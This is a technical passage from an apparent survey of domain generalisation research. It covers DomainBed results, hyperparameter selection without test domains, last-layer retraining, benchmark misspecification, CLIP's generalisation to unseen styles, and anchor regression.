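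WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, including the satellite images and wildlife pictures on which Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER. Its Camelyon17 dataset has 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, three for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing. The task is to detect tumours. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) prefer Camelyon17 because tumours are equally common at every hospital, whereas in TerraIncognita the class proportions change along with the pictures.

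### The DomainBed comparison

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under identical conditions. It contains the five datasets in the table, the coloured digits and a set of rotated digits. They tested ordinary training and eight other methods, tried 20 random choices of settings for each, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for every dataset except the digits.

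The table shows accuracy in the held-out domains. CORAL is a method that matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| Domain-adversarial | 84.6% | 78.7% | 65.4% | 48.4% | 38.4% | 66.4% |
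| Domain-adversarial, within classes | 82.8% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 47.6% | 38.9% | 66.1% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 77.7% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |

No method averaged more than one point above ordinary training. Ordinary training also beat the best published results the researchers could find on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome by 1.2 to 2 points. They attribute this to careful tuning, strong augmentation and a larger network than most earlier studies used.

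DomainBed randomly distorts the colours of training images and turns one in ten grey, whichever method is being tested. This is a mild version of training on many styles, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features. Their experiments therefore show that penalties added almost nothing to a well-tuned network that was already learning to ignore some colour, but provide little evidence about whether ignoring style helps at all.

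### Choosing settings without the test domain

Every invariance penalty has a weight that someone must choose. In ordinary machine learning, researchers try several values and keep the model that does best on held-out data similar to the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, and the results for the coloured digits show how much this matters.

| How to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
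|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on each training domain when left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when the model is chosen using the test domain, but the advantage almost disappears when it is chosen using only the training domains. Colour predicts the label well in the training domains, so IRM is less accurate there than ordinary training. Choosing the model with the highest training-domain accuracy therefore selects one that uses colour, usually because its IRM penalty is too weak to have any effect.

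The coloured digits have too few domains to choose IRM's settings by leaving out one training domain at a time, although this seems to be a better test of how a model will do on a new domain. With one of the three domains held out for testing and another for choosing settings, only one is left for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Accuracy also varies widely between the domains behind the 52% average. When the domain with reversed colours is among the training domains, colour predicts the label poorly overall, so ordinary training should learn shape and score about 73%. When that domain is held out, the model follows colour and scores about 10%, so the average of the three results (73, 73 and 10) is 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* reports the same pattern for several methods. Adding a training domain in which colour was also reversed brought the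 worst result much closer to the others, but adding one in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did not.

The choice of settings also matters for photographs. On TerraIncognita, choosing settings on the test domain raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%. None of the eight other methods beat ordinary training by that much when the researchers chose settings on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

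Choosing settings is still a problem. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. It compares the saved version of each model that looked best on the training domains with the version that was actually best in the test domain. For the most complete combinations of methods, the versions chosen using the training domains achieved only 53% of the possible gain when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

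Choosing settings on a separate domain, as in WILDS, doesn't always help either. On Camelyon17, Galstyan's team found practically no correlation between accuracy at the hospital used to choose settings and accuracy at the test hospital. A single extra hospital may differ from the training hospitals in ways that the test hospital doesn't. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing each trained model on several held-out domains, partly because this makes it harder to tune a model to one of them.

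### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores have risen a lot since DomainBed, but methods now also start from better pretrained networks, called backbones. Chen and Seghouane (2026) complain in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* that recent methods often rely on larger models to cope with new domains. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same backbone for every method.

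Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, did this with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using OpenCLIP weights trained on 400 million captioned web images. The scores are averages over the five datasets.

| Method, all on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.5% |
| Ordinary training | 65.5% |
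| CORAL | 65.0% |
| MPA: average the network's weights over the course of training | 73.6% |
| MIRO: keep features close to the pretrained ones | 75.0% |
| CLIPood: keep weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training that includes the test domain | 86.8% |

Ordinary training lowered the network's accuracy by 6 points, to 65.5%. That is barely above the 63.8% that ResNet-50 averaged on the same datasets in DomainBed, so ordinary training lost most of the benefit of the better backbone. CLIPood scored 12.6 points higher than ordinary training, but only 6.6 points higher than the network before any fine-tuning. The successful methods mostly preserve what the network had already learned. CORAL, the only method in this comparison designed to make features similar across domains, scored slightly below ordinary training.

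The room left for improvement depends on the dataset. On PACS, the untouched network scored 97.0%, compared with 97.2% for a network also trained on the test domain. On TerraIncognita, CLIPood scored 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for the network also trained on the test domain.

Suppressing style does much better in Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. Their method takes the phrase "a photo of a" plus the name of each class, and computes CLIP's encoding of that phrase. This encoding is the anchor for the class and never changes. Training pulls each image's features $Z$ towards the anchor of its class, and two further terms make the features of a class point in the same direction and line up with the anchor. The aim is to minimise

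$$-I(Z;Y) + \beta\, I(Z; X \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The second part measures how much the features reveal about an image beyond its class, and that includes its style.

The baseline in the table trains only a last layer on top of the frozen backbone.

| Backbone and pretraining | Baseline | Best earlier method | Text anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
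| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 67.3% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 75.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

The highest score is 22.3 points above the lowest. Changing the backbone accounts for 11.7 of those points and changing the method for the other 10.6. But the second figure overstates the method's contribution, because the anchors come from CLIP even when the backbone doesn't. When Lyou's team replaced them with random anchors on ResNet-50, accuracy on OfficeHome fell only from 79.0% to 76.6%, still well above the baseline of 68.4%. On DomainNet, which has far more classes, it fell from 58.3% to 36.4%, below the baseline of 41.2%. Without CLIP, the best ResNet-50 method with results on all five datasets averaged 67.4%, a gain of 3.4 points.

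The highest scores are also surprising compared with those of Teterwak's team. With a CLIP backbone, Lyou's method scored 75.8% on DomainNet without training on the test domain, while Teterwak's network scored 70.4% after training on it. The two teams used different CLIP weights, but an independent replication would still be worthwhile.

Other recent comparisons have results closer to DomainBed's. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen, so that only the training objective differs. Ordinary training and IRM both score 62.2% on PACS, and they differ by less than half a point on VLCS and OfficeHome. The paper's own method improves the averages by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Napoli and Borin compared 13 training objectives on their sensor data and found that the alternatives rarely beat ordinary training consistently. Changes to the network's architecture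 helped more, and some combinations improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains.

### Core features that the last layer underuses

One explanation for these results is that ordinary training already learns the core features, and the only problem is that the last layer gives them too little weight. A penalty that reshapes the whole network would then address the wrong problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinarily trained networks represent both the object and the background. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

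1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Take a much smaller dataset in which every combination of class and style is equally common, and compute the network's features for it.
3. Throw away the last layer and fit a new one to those features by logistic regression.

Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes $1 \times \text{bird} + 3 \times \text{background}$, a waterbird on land gets $1 - 3 = -2$ and is classified as a landbird. In the balanced data, the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so a new last layer trained on that data might compute $2 \times \text{bird} + 0 \times \text{background}$. The same waterbird now gets +2, with the rest of the network unchanged.

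On Waterbirds and CelebA, this procedure gives much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 92%. The core features must therefore have already been present in a form that a linear layer could use.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, also argue that the bottleneck in handling new domains is learning a robust predictor from existing features, and that a little data from the new domain is enough to retrain the last layer very well. Without such data, they propose adjusting the features of each training domain to a common form and fitting one linear predictor across all the domains. On features from fine-tuned networks, this did at least as well as earlier methods.

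Retraining the last layer isn't a fair comparison for domain generalisation methods, though. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that it needs a small dataset free of the misleading link, so somebody has to know the style feature or have data from the new domain. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, so retraining that layer may not recover them. When they fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks.

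### Penalties that miss their target

Another explanation blames the penalties, which may fail to make features invariant in the new domain or may damage them in the process. Galstyan and colleagues found a way to measure both problems. For a trained network, they compare four error rates:

- $e'_0$ is the network's error in the training domains.
- $e'_1$ is the error in the test domains of the best last layer for those domains alone.
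- $e'_2$ is the error in the test domains of the best last layer for training and test domains together.
- $e'_3$ is the network's actual error in the test domains.

The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2).$$

If the four rates are 2%, 5%, 8% and 30%, the features are fine, and 22 of the 30 points come from a badly chosen last layer. If they are 2%, 25%, 27% and 30%, the features themselves have lost the information, and a new last layer can't help much. Computing these rates requires labels from the test domains, so they can be used to diagnose a failure but not to train the model.

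The team first tested a version of the coloured digits in which each digit has its own colour within a domain and the colours differ between domains. Nearly every method, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable by their features. The features of new domains still differed from those of the training domains, and the error on new domains was usually above 80%. The features separated the digits within each new domain, but the last layer couldn't use that separation to classify them correctly.

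The one exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At the right penalty weight, its error was 9%, the same as in training. With a heavier penalty, the features collapsed and even the training error rose.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, the largest part of the error in the better models came from features that no longer separated tumours from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Even in ordinary training without a penalty, the hospitals became harder to tell apart as training went on, and the features for the test hospital often got worse. Across models, invariance did not correlate with accuracy.

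Galstyan and colleagues then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only the last layer. The error at the test hospital was 7.7% with ordinary training and 8.1% with IRM. Ordinary training without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had an error of 7.0%. The best possible last layer would have had an error of about 6.2%. A network trained from random starting weights had an error of 28.7%. That network had a different design and no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much freezing the features helped by itself.

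*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a simpler way that penalties do harm. The error in a new domain is at most the training error plus the gap between the training domains and the new one. A penalty is meant to shrink the gap, but if it raises the training error by more, the model gets worse everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without increasing the training loss, and reports results that support this explanation. This constraint would hurt performance on the coloured digits, where a model can't ignore colour without raising its training loss.

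### Benchmarks that never punish the use of style

A third possibility is that the benchmarks are at fault. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that makes relying on style harmful, so a model that ignores style has no advantage on them.

Suppose a core feature predicts the correct label 80% of the time in every domain, and a style feature does so 90% of the time in training. Each model uses the style feature for some share of images and the core feature for the rest, and this share differs between models. The table shows their accuracy in training and in two possible test domains.

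| Share of images for which the model follows style | Training | Test, style right 85% | Test, style right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 60% |

In the first test domain, style is less reliable than in training, but the models that use it most still do best. Accuracy in this domain rises with accuracy in training, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In the second test domain, the models that use style most do worst. Models that ignore style can therefore score best on a benchmark only if the link between style and class weakens enough or reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, derives such a condition.

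Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found "accuracy on the line" in most of them, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training domains also had higher accuracy on new domains. Such datasets are poor tests of whether suppressing style helps. The sixteen tabular tasks of Nastl and Hardt, in which models with all the features did best, may have the same limitation.

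Harmful shifts occur in practice, for instance when an X-ray model relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) points out that doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis, so the patients who most need the model don't have one yet. A test set full of treated patients would not reveal this problem. Salaudeen's team recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change correlations like this one, and reporting results for each dataset separately because averages can hide a failure.

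An average within a dataset can also hide a failure. If style is right for 90% of one group of test images and 60% of another, and the first group is four times as large, style is right 84% of the time overall. In the example above, models that follow style would still do better overall, but they would do poorly on the smaller group, which makes up a fifth of the images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. They found coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the test images, in which models with higher training-domain accuracy did worse. Because they searched specifically for these subsets, their results show that such failures exist but not how common they are among randomly chosen images.

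### Telling the explanations apart

IRM beat ordinary training by 11.7 points on the coloured digits, where the style reverses, when DomainBed's researchers chose settings on the test domain. Choosing them this way removes the problem of tuning. IRM matched ordinary training on OfficeHome and was 2.5 points behind on PACS, which is what one would expect if the benchmarks are the main problem. But its lead on the coloured digits vanished once the researchers chose settings without the test domain, so better benchmarks alone wouldn't make it win. The penalties that beat ordinary training under a reversed style usually had extra information, such as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's IDs or the group labels used to tune Just Train Twice.

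*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a related reason why results differ between datasets. Methods that suppress style do well when the style feature is simple and its link to the class changes a lot, as with colour in the digits or background in Waterbirds. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs and drawings are subtler and involve many features at once. The amount of data also matters. In the paper's test on coloured digits, IRM scored 72.0% against 69.0% for ordinary training with 500 training images, but its lead was only 1 point with 2,000.

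Whether the last layer is the problem seems to depend on the network's features. Galstyan's measurements on coloured digits suggest that it is, as do retraining results for Waterbirds and CelebA. On Camelyon17, a network trained from scratch had lost the information that a new last layer would need, while a frozen pretrained network had kept most of it. The last layer is therefore most plausibly the problem in networks with good pretraining, which now include most of those in use.

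The results of Lyou and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that ignoring style can't improve benchmark accuracy. With a ResNet-50 backbone, adding the two terms that remove variation within each class raised accuracy from 92.6% to 96.9% on PACS and from 35.5% to 58.3% on DomainNet. Neither dataset was built to reverse the link between style and class. However, the terms remove all variation within a class, not just variation in style, so the gain may come from making the classes easier to separate. Testing the terms on data where the link does reverse, such as the coloured digits, would help show whether this is the case. If they only make the classes more compact, the model should still rely on colour and fail when the link reverses.

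## Whether large pretrained models handle new styles or have already seen them

The backbones that lead the benchmarks learned from hundreds of millions of web images before fine-tuning. Researchers who hold out the sketches in PACS exclude them only from fine-tuning, and the backbone has probably already seen plenty of other sketches. The OpenCLIP network that Teterwak's team tested scored 97.0% on PACS with no further training. It may have learned to recognise a horse in any style, or it may have learned photographs and drawings of horses separately, in which case its score is poor evidence about styles that are missing from the web.

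### CLIP trained without drawings

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated the two explanations by taking the drawings out of the training data. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, in a version without duplicates that has about 200 million images. They then sorted these images as follows:

1. Label 19,000 of the web images by hand as photograph, rendition or ambiguous, along with 12,000 images from standard test sets. Images with fine-grained texture counted as photographs, and images with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Collages, or a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, were ambiguous.
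2. Train classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled web images.
3. Raise each classifier's confidence threshold until 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct.
4. Run the classifiers on the whole collection and keep only what they accept.

At the strict threshold, the classifier for photographs found only 41% of the photographs in the validation set. But the collection is so large that filtering still left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because many of them were mixed too. By a looser threshold, about 10% of the images in ImageNet-R, a standard test set of renditions, are photographs.

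They then trained CLIP from scratch on several datasets of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
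| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Training on the random web images worked almost as well with far fewer renditions, an estimated 4.5 to 8 million, though that set also included many ambiguous images.

The model trained only on photographs did generalise a little. Its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, which is below 1% with this many classes. If the classifiers missed some renditions, the true figure would be somewhat lower.

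The gap remained when Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, on most of the rendition tests, the model trained on photographs was only about 40% as accurate as one trained on random web images. They expect the same at larger scales. This is an extrapolation, since current models train on far more images, but the ratio showed no sign of improving as the datasets grew.

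The team did not match the kinds of object in the photographs to those in the renditions. Some things, such as dragons, appear on the web mostly as drawings, so a model trained without drawings might never learn those classes. This can't explain much of the drop, though, because accuracy did not fall on the test sets of photographs, which cover largely the same classes.

The variety of the web images still seems to help with new photographs. On three test sets of unusual or newly collected photographs, the model trained only on photographs was as robust, relative to what its ImageNet accuracy would predict, as models trained on the full mixture. So Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP owes its robustness to its training images still holds, but its robustness to renditions comes mostly from having renditions among those images.

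### Why removing near-duplicates missed this

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and several of the same researchers had looked for test images in CLIP's training data. They removed about 12 million images that closely resembled any image in six standard test sets, then trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell only slightly, which suggested that CLIP could generalise to new styles.

The search compared individual images, so it would miss different images in a similar style. If a test set contained a pencil sketch of a guitar, the search would remove copies and near-copies of that sketch, but it would leave a pencil sketch of a violin, or a charcoal drawing of a guitar from another angle. A model can learn what sketches look like from the images that remain.

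Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the pruned dataset and found that at least 6.4% of the images, more than 11 million, were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. Random web images with 4.5 to 8 million renditions had been nearly as useful as a dataset with 13 million, so one wouldn't expect the pruning to make much difference.

Domain contamination occurs when the training data include images in the same style as the test images, even if they include none of the test images themselves. Checking for copies, the usual precaution against leaked test data, can't detect it.

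### Learning one style from others

Mayilvahanan's team treated all renditions as one domain, so their experiment can't show whether a model that has seen paintings and clip art can handle sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with much smaller CLIP models. They started with roughly half a million captioned images, nearly all photographs, and added images from DomainNet, which has five styles besides photographs.

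For each style they picked the same 15 classes for testing, including banana, lion, penguin and saxophone. The model always had to choose among all 345 of DomainNet's classes. The researchers compared four training mixtures:

- photographs only;
- photographs and the four other styles, with the test style held out entirely;
- photographs and the test style, but without the 15 tested classes in that style;
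- photographs, the four other styles, and the test style without the 15 tested classes.

For comparison, the last column of the table shows the fourth mixture with the tested classes put back, which is roughly the best such a model could do.

| Test style | Photographs only | Other styles added | Part of test style added | Both added | Both, with tested classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 19.2% | 28.1% | 44.3% |
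| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

For sketches, training on other styles closed 10.6 of the 24.8 points between the first and last columns. This is real generalisation to an unseen style and supports training on many styles, but more than half the gap remained. Training on other styles didn't help with paintings, and quick drawings (rough line doodles) stayed below 5% unless the model had seen doodles of the tested classes.

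How well a model handles a new style also depends on which other styles it has seen. Clip art and paintings were the most helpful styles for sketches, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or made results slightly worse. Sketches were in turn the most helpful style for clip art. Whether a style is "unseen" is therefore a matter of degree, since a model trained on clip art has already learned something about sketches.

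For every style except quick drawings, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of missing images put back. The models needed all of these images to reach the accuracies in the last column, so a handful of sketches was not enough to teach them the style.

This generalisation doesn't seem to depend on captions. An ordinary classifier trained on class labels scored 27.4% on held-out sketches, a little below CLIP, but did better than CLIP on held-out clip art (30.8%) and quick drawings (10.1%).

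### Why seeing some classes can hurt the others

In the table, a model that has seen sketches of 330 classes does worse on sketches of the other 15 than a model that has never seen a DomainNet sketch (28.1% against 30.1%), though one would expect it to do better. The difference is small, but the same thing happened for clip art and paintings without the other styles.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models learn a shortcut. In training, every sketch shows one of the 330 classes and none shows a banana, so a model can lower its training loss by learning that a sketch is never a banana. That rule is wrong only in the test. Style now helps predict the class, as compression did in the eyeglasses experiment. Random repainting avoids this because it gives every class the same chance of appearing in each style.

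To check, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of things that were not among the 345 possible answers. The model still saw sketches, but could no longer learn which answers to favour when given one. Accuracy on the 15 tested classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles in the mixture, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. The ordinary classifier also improved, from 22.2% to 30.1%.

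So partial exposure to a style helps by several points once the shortcut is gone. But whoever trains a general-purpose model doesn't know which classes its users will ask about, so they can't choose the sketches accordingly. A web collection probably has many such gaps, with plenty of drawings of cats and few of, say, circuit breakers.

It's unclear whether the effect shrinks with scale. When the base was about 10 million web images and the mixture included the other styles, models that had seen part of the test style did slightly better than those that had not. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to domain contamination, because the web images already include many sketches and clip-art images. The "photographs only" model trained on them scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding other styles raised this only to 51.2%. But adding only sketches of the 330 classes lowered the score to 41.7%, so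 the harm remained in that mixture.

### Separate routes through the network

The network could clearly learn to recognise quick drawings, since it got 50.7% right for the classes it had seen in that style. But it got only 1.7% right for the 15 classes it had not seen in that style.

Kempf and colleagues first tested whether the captions caused the low accuracy. Half the captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a dog", which could push the network to store doodles separately from other images. They retrained the network with captions that said only "image" or "picture". The final features of quick drawings then lined up much better with those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%.

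They then looked at the layers before the final features. For each class in each style, they estimated which neurons contributed most to the prediction, and which earlier neurons fed into those. This gives a small graph, called a circuit, for each combination, such as photographed dogs or painted dogs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for quick drawings had a similarity of 0.218 to those of other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the rest. Quick drawings also shared fewer important neurons.

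They attribute this to the network having built a partly separate route for doodles. The route works for the classes it was trained on, but it doesn't use what the network learned about bananas from photographs. When generalisation was better, the styles also shared more features. Adding other styles to the training data raised the overlap between styles in the most important features by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art.

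This is suggestive, but it is a correlation over a handful of styles, and quick drawings are unusual in other ways. An experiment that forced the network to process different styles in more similar ways, and then measured accuracy, would be much better evidence. The result with neutral captions is perhaps more useful for domain generalisation, because many invariance penalties try to align the final features of different domains, and here the predictions were still wrong even though the features were aligned.

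### If the training data cover every style

For a developer, it makes no practical difference whether a model generalises to new styles if the training data cover every style that users will ever supply. Someone who photographs a sketch and asks what it shows doesn't care whether the model learned to recognise it from photographs or from a million sketches. Adding styles to the training data also has little downside, since adding 13 million renditions lowered the score of Mayilvahanan's model on photographs by less than a point.

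The word "every" is too strong in this reply, because it fails for styles that are rare on the web or that didn't exist when the data was collected. Models can also do worse on styles that are common online, such as sketches and blurred pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary CLIP model correctly classifies 66.7% of ImageNet photographs, 46.1% of sketches of the same classes, and 25.5% of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because a sketch or a damaged photograph contains less information than a clean photograph, but having seen a style isn't enough for a model to handle it as well as it handles photographs.

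Adjusting the model to the unlabelled test images helped only moderately. Of more than 20 such methods, the best on sketches raised accuracy to 52.1%, and a different method did best on damaged photographs, at 30.9%. One method raised accuracy on a set of difficult photographs from 47.9% to 56.1% but lowered it on sketches to 35.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that no approach is best for all shifts.

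*LAION-C* (2025) is the most direct test of new styles. Because blur and digital damage are now too common on the web to count as new, the benchmark uses distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. Most models found these harder than the older kinds of damage, especially at high intensity, but the best models matched or beat people. This is evidence that large models can recognise styles they haven't already seen, at least for distortions of photographs. The models and people often failed on different images, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that they see the pictures in the same way.

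Results are mixed for models that describe images in words. *SAVER* (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro write one-sentence captions for images in several styles, and measured how often a caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image.

| Model | Original | Cartoon | Painting | Sketch | Graffiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.7% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

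Both models made more errors on cartoons, paintings and sketches than on the original images, even though these styles are among the most common on the web. Turning an image into a cartoon can distort or remove an object, so some of the extra errors may come from the conversion. Both models date from 2024, and current models may well do better.

ASCII art, or pictures made from typed characters, is a rarer style. In *ASCIIBench* (2025), models classified these pictures more accurately when given only an image than when given the characters as text or both together. The content was the same each time, so the difference came from the input format.

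How developers train a model after pretraining also matters. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes tests on geometry diagrams with altered structure. Models fine-tuned on example answers did much worse on the altered diagrams, a weakness that their public benchmark scores did not reveal. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, became more consistent across versions of a diagram.

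Fine-tuning can also undo the coverage that the reply depends on. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet gets worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet. The paper warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore domains could make it forget useful features. It proposes making the model more aware of the domain instead, so that it can separate domain information from class information. The researchers simulated unseen styles by making CLIP unlearn some domains, which avoids training a new model without them.

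### Consistency in current models

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that change names, the order of clauses, or the layout of an image. About 58% of the questions include an image.

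The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. The stricter score counts a family as solved only if the model gets all four questions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that score. The table shows four of the 18 models and also gives their strict scores on two kinds of question.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
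|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers all have to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would solve about 70% of the families. It solves 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, while it answers close variants of them correctly.

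The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the set is harder than a random sample of easy questions. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, fewer than the best models did.

These results measure consistency, and changes of style explain at most a small part of the inconsistency. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others with the same input, so no shift was involved. The variants also mix changes of wording, layout and detail, and no set of questions in the benchmark differs only in whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing.

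Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and neither is mainly a failure to recognise something in an unfamiliar style. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

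A smaller group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, relates more closely to what models have already seen. In these, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. The first kind of error resembles the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues suspected in CLIP, where the model gives a sketch of a new class the name of a class it has already seen as a sketch.

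## What a fixed set of domains guarantees against an unseen adversarial shift

Even the largest web collection leaves some styles out, so a model will sometimes meet conditions that its training data never showed. What anyone can guarantee about its errors then depends on the kind of shift. Suppose ten hospitals supply scans for training, and their machines differ only in brightness. Three things could go wrong later:

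- An eleventh hospital's scans are brighter than all the others. The shift is stronger than before, but in a direction that already varied.
- The eleventh hospital's machine adds a grainy texture that none of the ten produces. This is an unseen shift direction.
- Somebody studies the model and alters individual scans to make it give wrong answers.

### A stronger shift in a familiar direction

For linear regression, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a guarantee against the brighter scans. Their method needs an anchor $A$, a variable that records where differences in the data come from, such as the hospital or the experimental batch, and that none of the other variables influences. It splits each prediction error $Y - X^\top b$ into the part that the anchor predicts, written $P_A(Y - X^\top b)$, and the rest. If the anchor is the hospital, the first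 part is just the average error at that hospital. The method then chooses the coefficients $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((Y - X^\top b) - P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model more for predicting too high at one hospital and too low at another. As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

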